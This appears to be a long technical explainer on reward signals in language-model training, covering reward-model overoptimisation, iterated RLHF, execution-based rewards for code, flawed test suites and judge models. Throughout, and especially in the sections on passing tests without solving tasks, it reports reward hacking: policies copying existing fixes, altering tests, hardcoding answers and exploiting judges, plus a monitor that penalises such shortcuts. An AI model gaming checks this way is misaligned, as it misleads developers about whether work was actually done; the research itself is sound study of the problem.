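The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4, and the gain has disappeared by the time the divergence reaches 55. If $b$ is 0.4, the score peaks at 1.79, at a divergence of 20. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before the gold score starts to fall.

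Larger proxies did help in this way. As proxies grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, $b$ fell smoothly, while $a$ hardly changed under reinforcement learning. More data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

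The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out the error that arises because real annotators can choose a response that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their work.

Later experiments found the same pattern in other settings. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and again saw quality fall during RLHF while the training objective improved. A separate language model detected more of this decline than a large reward model trained on the same comparisons as the smaller reward models, which suggests that evaluators with the same training data miss some of the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, with half the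 error of a quadratic curve. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

Gao's curves are initially roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved that this relationship is exact only in special cases, such as normally distributed rewards. In general, the largest possible gain in the reward being optimised is $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. They also found that best-of-*n* sampling came close to this limit in summarisation and safety tasks, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. This agrees with Gao's finding that reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may be a poor guide for another.

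### Fresh comparisons and better reward models

If the reward model errs because the policy's responses are unfamiliar to it, one remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's current responses, retrain the reward model on them and continue training the policy. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, four rounds would raise the gold score by 5.1 at the distance where a single round would leave it unchanged. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

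Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. After one round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

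Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was the most reliable choice, though it discarded earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from overoptimisation, partly because their responses had become less varied.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining can even reinforce a reward model's errors. The policy's responses determine the next reward model's training data, so a policy that has settled on overrated responses skews that data. The paper shows that the full policy gradient contains the usual term and a second term for how current responses affect the next reward model. Standard training ignores the second term. Adding it back as a penalty prevented the collapse in small simulations and in training Llama-3.2-1B.

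In their small-scale tests, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. But Wolf's smallest proxies had only a hundredth as many parameters as the gold model, and four rounds of retraining still helped, even when each proxy was trained on only the latest comparisons. Retraining seems to risk this feedback loop but not usually cause it.

Another reply is to train a better reward model in the first place, which Gao's results support. More data helps slowly, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove under simplified assumptions that the achievable gain grows roughly as

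$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 choices by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, that 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. They tested best-of-*n* sampling and an idealised form of KL-penalised training, but did not train a policy.

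### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty and *early stopping*, which ends training before quality falls, both limit how much the policy can exploit the reward model's flaws without fixing them. In Gao's experiments they had the same effect. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier but didn't improve it at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings, and a later result suggests that it does. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) stopped every run early, and the policies with a KL penalty still beat those without one at all three model sizes.

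To stop training at the right time, a developer needs a measure of quality other than the preference score, which keeps rising after quality peaks. In practice, people or a separate evaluator must check samples during training.

Aouad's formula implies that the limit on KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller limit leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to forecast the true quality of the trained policy's responses. They average the true quality of the untrained policy's responses, weighting each one by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its preference score. The table of median functions uses the same calculation. The calculation typically needs fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, or more when the KL penalty is weak, and it requires knowing the true quality of those responses.

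### Changing the score

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation, the last of which lowers the reward when the models disagree. Because preference scores from different models have no shared zero, the researchers first had to train each model to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

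The benefit of using an ensemble of reward models depended on how different the models were. With best-of-*n* sampling on summaries, a single 3-billion-parameter reward model selected responses that beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models from one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and one of five separately pretrained models reached 90%. Even an ensemble of separately pretrained models could not correct mistakes that all its members shared. In RLHF, training with one such ensemble doubled the length of the summaries and led the policy to copy more from the source text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain that independent errors shrink with the square root of the number of models, but the policy still learns any bias the models share.

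Bounding or reshaping the score limits the reward for extreme values. One way is to pass the score through the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the median functions, this changes the GRPO advantages of A, B, C and D from 0, 0.53, 1.07 and -1.60 to 0.18, 0.64, 0.86 and -1.68. C's lead over B shrinks from 0.53 to 0.22, so training favours C less strongly. C still comes first, as it would under any reshaping that preserves the order of the scores.

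The sigmoid also requires a suitable zero point for the scores. Scores of 101, 102, 103 and 98 would fit the comparisons equally well, but the sigmoid would turn all four into almost exactly 1. A developer can avoid this by first subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Bounding the scores has some theoretical support, since Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a worst-case loss that grows exponentially with the largest possible score divided by $\beta$.

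A length penalty subtracts an amount that grows with the number of tokens. It directly targets the known bias toward long responses, but the policy may exploit a different bias instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate without relieving overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. The reward can also favour short responses, and a length penalty would encourage that bias. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer mistakes.

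### Gradient regularisation

In February 2026, Ackermann and colleagues proposed changing which high-scoring policies training finds. They argue that exploits tend to be *sharp* maxima, where a small change to the policy's weights would lower the reward a great deal. Their method, gradient regularisation, steers training towards flatter ones by maximising

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

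where $J$ is the expected reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty on steep slopes.

The method's rationale is that if true quality changes gradually from one response to the next, two nearly identical responses should have similar scores. A large gap between them means that the reward model is wrong about at least one. Regions where the score changes little between similar responses contain fewer such gaps, so the score should be more accurate there. The proof assumes responses that vary continuously, which text does not, so the support for using the method on language models is experimental.

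Each update computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the gradient is changing. In one mathematics experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on general instructions with Qwen 2.5 policies of three sizes. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the comparisons for the reward model and also judged how often each policy's responses beat a set of reference answers.

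| Training | 0.5B parameters | 1.5B parameters | 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before RLHF | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The resets periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model, they raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy from 62.2% to 78.1%. Ackermann and colleagues also attribute this gain to flatter maxima, because simply weakening the KL penalty did not produce the same gain.

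Gradient regularisation gave the best result at every size, though the margin was under 2 points for the two smaller policies. When the researchers repeated the whole 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with new reward models, regularisation helped most when the reward model was weak. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the win rates show how well each policy learned that model's preferences, including any mistaken ones.

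Gradient regularisation does not protect against a reward maximum that is flat but wrong. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could cause reward hacking in that case, though they did not see this happen. A general preference for confident explanations might be an example, because small changes in wording would barely affect the score.

### Information the score lacks

None of these remedies checks whether function C works. C stays the most likely response at every strength of KL penalty and keeps the highest score after reshaping. Reward models trained on the choices of people who overlooked its bug will tend not to penalize the bug either, however many of them a developer averages. A length penalty would lower C's rank only if C were long.

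Two sets of comparisons can be identical even though the function that annotators preferred works in one case and fails in the other. Any method that relies only on the comparisons will train the same policy in both cases, and so will reinforce a broken function in one of them. New comparisons do not help if the new annotators also judge the code by reading it. Running both functions on a list of even length shows which one fails.

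## What running the code shows

Preference scores reward the buggy median function C. Running the code can catch the bug, but only if the tests include an input that triggers it.

### From response to reward

The check has four steps.

1. Extract the program from the response. In a short exercise, this is a block of code. An agent that repairs existing software produces a *patch*, a set of changes to the project's files.
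2. Start a sandbox that contains the software the program needs and isolates it from everything else.
3. Run the program against the tests, with limits on time and memory.
4. Convert the results into a reward.

Let $s_k$ be 1 if the program passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails, for $K$ tests. The two simplest rewards are

$$R_{\text{all}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if every } s_k = 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{rate}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

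The first is all-or-nothing. The second gives partial credit equal to the *pass rate*, the share of tests passed.

Running code in isolation protects the reward from cheating, as well as protecting the machine. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, uses a component that the agent cannot modify to restrict network access. It also hides the project's history while the agent works, since later versions may contain the fix.

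Time limits keep a few endless loops from holding up training. *Code-A1* (2026), for example, stops each program after 10 seconds. If the task states a time limit and the sandbox is working, a program that exceeds the limit should fail. But a timeout can hide other faults. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reran timed-out competition programs with 100 times as much time, and 5% to 14% of them ran out of memory. A developer who wants to reward speed separately from correctness should not treat those programs as merely slow.

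Test results can also be wrong because the machine running the code failed. When rewards rose slowly and training runs crashed, the developers of the coding model KAT-Coder first blamed their training algorithm. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that about 16% of the early attempts they sampled contained at least one sandbox failure. Nearly full disks caused timeouts in 6% to 7% of attempts, and faulty system settings corrupted the test results of 6% to 7% of samples. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2% and training collapses became about a tenth as frequent.

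If a sandbox still doesn't respond after five retries, *Code-A1* gives the response a reward of 0, on the grounds that all responses in the group then have the same reward and an advantage of zero. This is true only if the failure affects the whole group. If 15 of 16 responses pass and the sandbox fails on the other one, a reward of 0 gives that response an advantage of -3.87, however good its code is. Leaving that response out of the group is safer, but only faults that the program didn't cause should be excluded. Otherwise, a policy could avoid a bad score by crashing the sandbox.

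### What a pass establishes

Passing the tests shows only that the program behaved as required on the inputs tried. Suppose the test suite for the median function contains only [5], [3, 1, 2] and [9, 7, 8, 1, 4]. C passes because it is wrong only on lists of even length. A, B and C each earn 1 and D earns 0, so GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.58 and D an advantage of -1.73. Training therefore reinforces C as strongly as A and B, even though C is incorrect.

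Adding [1, 2, 3, 4] to the suite changes C's advantage from 0.58 to -1. Adding [1, 2, 2, 3] would change nothing, because C returns the right answer when the two middle numbers are equal. A large suite can be weak if none of its tests catches the likely mistakes.

Program verification can prove that code meets a formal specification for every input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training with this method. But the proof rarely succeeds with only the code and the specification, and supplying whatever else it requires is the bottleneck in practice.

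Tests can also reject good code. The prompt for the median function doesn't specify how to handle an empty list, so a test that requires a particular error message would fail correct functions that produce a different one. Adding tests to catch more wrong programs can also make more correct ones fail. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests for one problem cut the false-positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct solutions that passed fell from 100% to 80.52%. Extra tests for some other problems used inputs outside the intended specification.

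### How often test suites are wrong

Much of the recent evidence comes from software-repair tasks built from GitHub. The agent reads a problem description and writes a patch, which must pass the tests that accompanied the original human fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that such tests can be too strict because developers wrote them to validate one specific change. Dataset builders usually check only that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the human fix.

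In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training set of coding tasks. Two language models looked for requirements that the tests checked but the problem description left out. They then wrote alternative fixes that differed on those points and ran the tests on them. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), a fix that at least one of the models considered reasonable failed the tests.

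One description, for example, asked for a warning about an outdated feature but did not specify the wording. The tests required the exact sentence from the human fix. All eight responses in one group added a warning, as the description asked, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only because of their wording. GRPO then reinforced the matching sentence.

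The same audit looked for false positives among 1,854 different patches that passed their tests. It counted a patch as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it had broken something that worked before. By this standard, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. The true share could be higher, because the method misses incomplete fixes. Two of the researchers each checked 15 of the verdicts and agreed with 10 and 12 of them, so some verdicts may be mistaken.

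Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reports lower rates for data that developers had already used to train coding agents. Rajan ran 873 passing patches from one training set alongside the reference fixes, and 19.4% of them gave a different result from the reference on an input that the problem description covered. Many of these differences were harmless, such as formatting changes, and a language model judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. The figure for a second training set was 5.4%. These rates are hard to compare with the 26.1% from SWE-Gym because the tasks, the models that wrote the patches and the definitions of an error all differ.

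Test suites look weaker when a model searches for gaps in them. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, Rajan asked models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. On 21.8% of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patch behaved differently on an input from the problem description. A test suite may therefore become inadequate as the policy gets stronger.

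### How test errors affect training

A policy trained on flawed tests can end up about as accurate as one trained on better tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models with GRPO on 250 simple Python tasks. Each model had five training runs with the original tests, about three per task, and five with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. In the main model's runs, the original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. An audit confirmed bugs in 47.57% of the rewarded programs that failed the generated tests. Yet after 400 steps, the policies' accuracy on new tasks differed by only 0.20 points. Wrong programs that passed were about as common at the start of training as later, so the policy was apparently repeating its existing mistakes, not learning to exploit the tests.

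In the SWE-Gym study, correcting the tasks made a bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Averaged over three runs, the audited tasks raised the share of problems solved from 60.2% to 62.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 53.5% to 56.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The audited set differed mainly because it left out tasks whose tests rejected good code.

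Adding tests that caught a quarter of the false positives made no detectable difference. However, the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so an improvement could have gone undetected. Both studies used small models and short training runs.

### Passing tests without solving the task

Reward hacking is a bigger risk when an agent can browse files and use a network. It may look up the original fix, alter the tests or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training an agent on software-repair tasks after removing later versions of each project and blocking unnecessary network access. The agent retrieved existing solutions in 4.32% of training attempts, and 72.34% of those attempts passed, compared with 59.99% of all attempts.

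The team then added a monitor that examined each attempt's commands, network use and file changes, and penalised suspicious shortcuts. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

| Share of attempts | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

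A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the policy that took shortcuts in more than a quarter of its attempts. The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because the same monitor supplied the penalty and measured the result, and any shortcut it missed counts as a legitimate pass.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and stronger models generally cheated more often. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking by subtracting a program's pass rate on hidden tests from its pass rate on the tests used during development. A program that passes 95% of the development tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points. The gap can reveal code that fits only the development tests, but not a copied fix that passes both suites.

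### When every response fails

If a policy solves a problem 2% of the time, the probability that a group of 16 responses contains no success is

$$0.98^{16} \approx 0.72$$

In those 72% of groups, every all-or-nothing reward is 0, so GRPO gets no training signal. A group would need 114 responses to have a 90% chance of containing at least one success. Very easy problems have the same drawback. If the policy succeeds 98% of the time, all 16 responses pass in 72% of groups.

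Developers often drop problems that the policy never solves. This saves computation, but it assumes the problems are hard when their tests may be wrong. In a sample of the original SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found tests that rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks their model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. Replacing the never-solved tasks did not improve the trained policy on average. The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved remained, and supplied about a fifth of the groups from which GRPO could learn.

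### Partial credit

Partial credit gives GRPO a training signal when no response passes every test, but it can also reinforce an incorrect program. Suppose the median suite has eight lists of odd length and two of even length, and the even ones expose C's bug. A and B pass all ten tests, C passes eight and D passes none. With the pass rate as the reward, C's advantage is 0.24, so training reinforces C despite the two failed tests. Under the all-or-nothing rule, C's advantage is -1.

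Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared all-or-nothing rewards with partial credit using three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters. With GRPO, partial credit made one model learn faster at first but did not reliably improve the final result. Qwen3-4B solved 46.4% of new problems on its first attempt after all-or-nothing training and 44.2% after training with partial credit. In the other three comparisons, the difference was at most 0.3 points. When the models had 16 attempts at each problem, those trained with all-or-nothing rewards scored 1.7 to 2.3 points higher in every comparison.

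The researchers examined 392 problems on which every response in a group had failed. A language model sorted the failed programs into those that needed only a small repair and those that took the wrong approach. On 57.4% of the problems, partial credit reinforced at least one program with the wrong approach and discouraged at least one that needed only a small repair. For example, one slow program passed 84% of its tests before it ran out of time and scored higher than a more promising program with a logical error.

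Even a small bonus for code that runs without an error can mislead training. In an experiment from *Agnostics* (2025), a program earned 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong answer, and 1 if it passed every test. The policy often wrote programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed answer such as "0". GRPO can amplify this bonus because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards in each group. If half the programs in a group print "0" and half crash, their advantages are 1 and -1, the same as if printing "0" earned a reward of 1.

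Some developers therefore make partial credit harder to earn. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests passed before the first failure, so passing the first eight of ten earns 0.64. *Beyond Binary* (2026) gives different weights to easy and hard tests. Li and colleagues also weighted tests by difficulty, but this did not consistently beat the all-or-nothing reward. KAT-Coder's developers give the main reward only to patches that pass every test. Failed attempts earn smaller rewards for passing some tests and for finding the relevant files. The KAT-Coder developers train with PPO, so the results for GRPO may not apply to their method.

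### What tests leave out

Median functions A and B both pass, so an execution check gives B no credit for its explanation. Most tests also don't measure whether code is readable or follows a project's unwritten conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. The patches came from agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, which had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers reviewed 296 contributions, and many of the rejections were for basic functional errors, not style.

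A reward model trained on code can score some of the qualities that tests miss. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, May 2026) introduced a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight programming languages. One program in each pair is better by one of five criteria. Many pairs are versions of a GitHub file before and after a change, and language models confirmed the purpose of the change.

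The researchers also trained their own reward models, called Themis-RM, on more than 350,000 pairs. Most training examples included an instruction naming the criterion to judge. The table shows how often several reward models scored the better program higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
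| Themis-RM-32B | 94% | 85% | 95% | 88% | 95% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 92% | 84% | 92% | 86% | 93% |
| Themis-RM-8B, trained only on correctness pairs | 90% | 59% | 70% | 62% | 76% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88% | 67% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87% | 65% | 72% | 75% | 75% |

So a reward model that has learned to recognise correct code does not necessarily recognise fast or readable code. The comparison somewhat favours Themis-RM, because its training data and the benchmark both include GitHub changes that the researchers collected in the same way, though from different projects and periods.

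Paul and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered to mislead a scorer. Themis-RM-32B scored the correct program higher in 81% to 83% of these pairs, depending on the programming language, compared with 57% to 58% for the Skywork model. Even the best model was wrong on almost one pair in five, and a policy in training could learn to write incorrect programs that score well. Where good tests exist, running them is a safer way to check correctness. A code reward model is more useful for comparing programs that all pass, or for scoring code that developers cannot easily run because it depends on other software.

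## What a judge model's score measures

A judge model's score is a language model's estimate of how well a response meets a standard. The judge can work out what median function C returns for [1, 2, 3, 4], even if no test includes that list. It can also give B credit for its explanation, which tests don't measure. But the estimate can be wrong, and the standard can leave out something important.

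### Four forms of judge

In one form, the judge picks the better of two responses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned these verdicts into rewards by giving each response the share of the other responses in its group that it beat. If a judge ranks the median functions B, A, C, D, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Training took roughly six times as long as with a judge that graded each response once, because the judge compared every pair. These rewards also average one half in every group, so they can't be used to tell whether the policy is improving. The paper instead tracked progress by comparing the policy's responses with GPT-4o's.

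A judge can instead give each response a single overall grade. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 9. Whole-number grades often tie, and a group of tied responses gives GRPO no training signal, so they averaged the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, if the judge assigns 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward is 7.4.

A rubric replaces the overall grade with separate yes-or-no questions, whose answers a formula combines.

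Developers can also train a judge by reinforcement learning to give any of these outputs. For grades from 0 to 9, Liu, Yu and colleagues rewarded the judge with

$$1-\frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is its grade and $s$ is the grade from a stronger reference judge. A grade that is off by two earns 0.95, and an invalid one earns -1. The judges had already learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, so this stage mostly fixed their formatting. The share of malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to under 1%.

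### Scoring response B with a rubric

Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $v_j$ be 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. The reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here is an illustrative rubric for the median functions, with the correct verdicts.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the right median for every non-empty list | 6 | Met | Met | – | – |
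| Explains how the code works | 3 | – | Met | Met | – |
| Says what happens with an empty list | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| Makes a false claim about the code | -4 | – | – | Met | – |
| **Reward** | | 0.6 | 0.9 | -0.1 | 0 |

B gets (6 + 3) / (6 + 3 + 1) = 0.9. The GRPO advantages are 0.60 for A, 1.32 for B, -1.08 for C and -0.84 for D, so training reinforces both working functions and favours the one with an explanation. Neither the preference score nor the tests did both on their own.

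Some developers use a version of the formula that adds credit for each fault a response avoids and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. B's reward would then be 13/14, or about 0.93. The advantages stay the same because, for any one prompt, this version only shifts and rescales the rewards.

The result depends on the judge detecting the bug. If C's confident explanation leads the judge to miss the bug, the judge marks the first criterion as met and the last as not met, and C earns 0.9. The advantages become 0 for A, 0.82 for both B and C, and -1.63 for D.

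### How a judge differs from a reward model

A reward model learns its standard implicitly from comparisons, while a judge can apply one that a developer has written down. If a developer decides that functions must handle empty lists, they can add a line to the judge's rubric instead of collecting new comparisons. A judge can also work through the case before it answers, for example by tracing the code on a short list.

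Judge models take time to generate their reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge to reason at different lengths. Agreement with the reference judge rose with length. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it was 79.9 with an average of 43 tokens of reasoning, 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. Hosting the reasoning judges took four machines with eight GPUs each, the same number used to train the policy. Some developers therefore call a judge only when a reward model is uncertain.

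Binary flexible feedback lies between the two. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) extracts principles with yes-or-no answers, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", from the comments that people write about responses. It then trains a reward model to predict whether a response satisfies a given principle. People make the judgements, as in ordinary RLHF, but each judgement refers to a stated standard, and a user can choose the principle when the model scores a response.

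Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that reward models trained this way can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on the same amount of data. Their best results were 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, a test for judge models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores higher on RM-Bench, at 92.8%. The researchers also used the method to train Qwen3-32B, which matched or exceeded o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on three general benchmarks. At least two of those benchmarks use judge models to score responses, so the result partly reflects which responses judge models favor. The method also can't recover what the commenters missed, so if they overlooked C's bug, the data will label C as accurate.

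### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

The largest comparison of judges used in training is *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, from September 2026. The researchers tested 52 language models as graders of medical answers and chose 12 to supply rewards, ranging from small open models to Grok 4.20. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, and the 8-billion-parameter policy on legal and financial questions from PRBench. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as reference judges, which measured the training judges' accuracy and scored the finished policies but never supplied rewards.

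The table shows results for some of the judges on hard HealthBench questions. F1 measures how well a judge agrees with the reference judges on which criteria a response meets, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement (F1) | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
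| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Training with LFM2 24B, the judge with the lowest agreement, produced poor policies, but among the other judges, higher agreement did not reliably lead to better policies. On the financial questions, training with six of the eight judges raised the policy's score from 0.23 to 0.45 or 0.46, although those judges' F1 ranged from 0.66 to 0.80. Training with GPT oss 120B, which had an F1 of 0.76, raised the score only to 0.38.

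Grading costs varied much more than results. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $99.70 with GPT-5.5, $0.77 with Gemma 4 31B, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT oss 20B. The reference judges graded one criterion per call and the training judges up to three, but most of the difference comes from lower prices per token. Grading the 96,000 responses of a 100-step run with self-hosted Gemma 4 26B takes about 14 hours on one H100 GPU.

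Across 18 combinations of dataset, difficulty and reference judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average 0.010 below the one trained with the best judge for each combination. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the reference judges. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy saved 99.7%, but the average gap rose to 0.027. Under that rule, the gap on the mixed HealthBench questions was 0.062, more than half of the possible improvement.

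The 0.010 gap is measured against the best of the judges used in training, and nobody trained a policy with Claude Opus 4.6 to see whether it would do better. The researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, so a developer choosing a judge in advance might do worse. They did not repeat runs under controlled conditions to measure how much results vary by chance.

The result is also weaker for small policies. On the mixed HealthBench questions, 7 of the 11 judges tried with the 1.7-billion-parameter policy made it worse, and the best judge raised its score only from 0.29 to 0.33.

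Some runs collapsed. With Qwen3 8B as the judge, all three policies finished below their starting scores, although this judge agreed with the reference judges as often as Gemma 4 26B did. The researchers could not find the cause. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's average response length fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

### Why agreement need not predict training results

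Agreement weights every verdict equally, but training depends on how verdicts change the relative rewards within a group, so a less accurate judge can be better for training. Suppose one judge wrongly marks all four median functions as describing what happens with an empty list. It gets 4 of 16 verdicts wrong (75% accuracy), but it adds 0.1 to every reward, so the advantages don't change. A second judge makes only two mistakes (88% accuracy), missing C's bug and its false claim, yet training with it reinforces the broken C as strongly as B.

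Researchers also usually measure agreement on a fixed set of responses, and a judge, like a reward model, may be less reliable on the unusual ones a policy learns to write. In a clear example from Liu, Yu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned had an agreement of 89.3 with their reference judge, and a 14-billion-parameter judge that used a rubric but did not reason had 89.7. According to the reference judge, training with the first greatly improved the policy, while training with the second eventually made it worse.

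The reference judge can be wrong. The three reference judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* all gave the same verdict on only 81.5% of criteria, and mistakes they share with a training judge count as agreement.

Agreement still has some value for predicting policy scores. When the researchers excluded the Qwen3 8B judge, whose runs had collapsed, accuracy explained about 65% as much of the variation in those scores as the judge's identity did. When they included it, no measure they tried explained more than about 10% as much for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

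### How policies exploit judges

Several 2026 experiments with longer training found more serious problems. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

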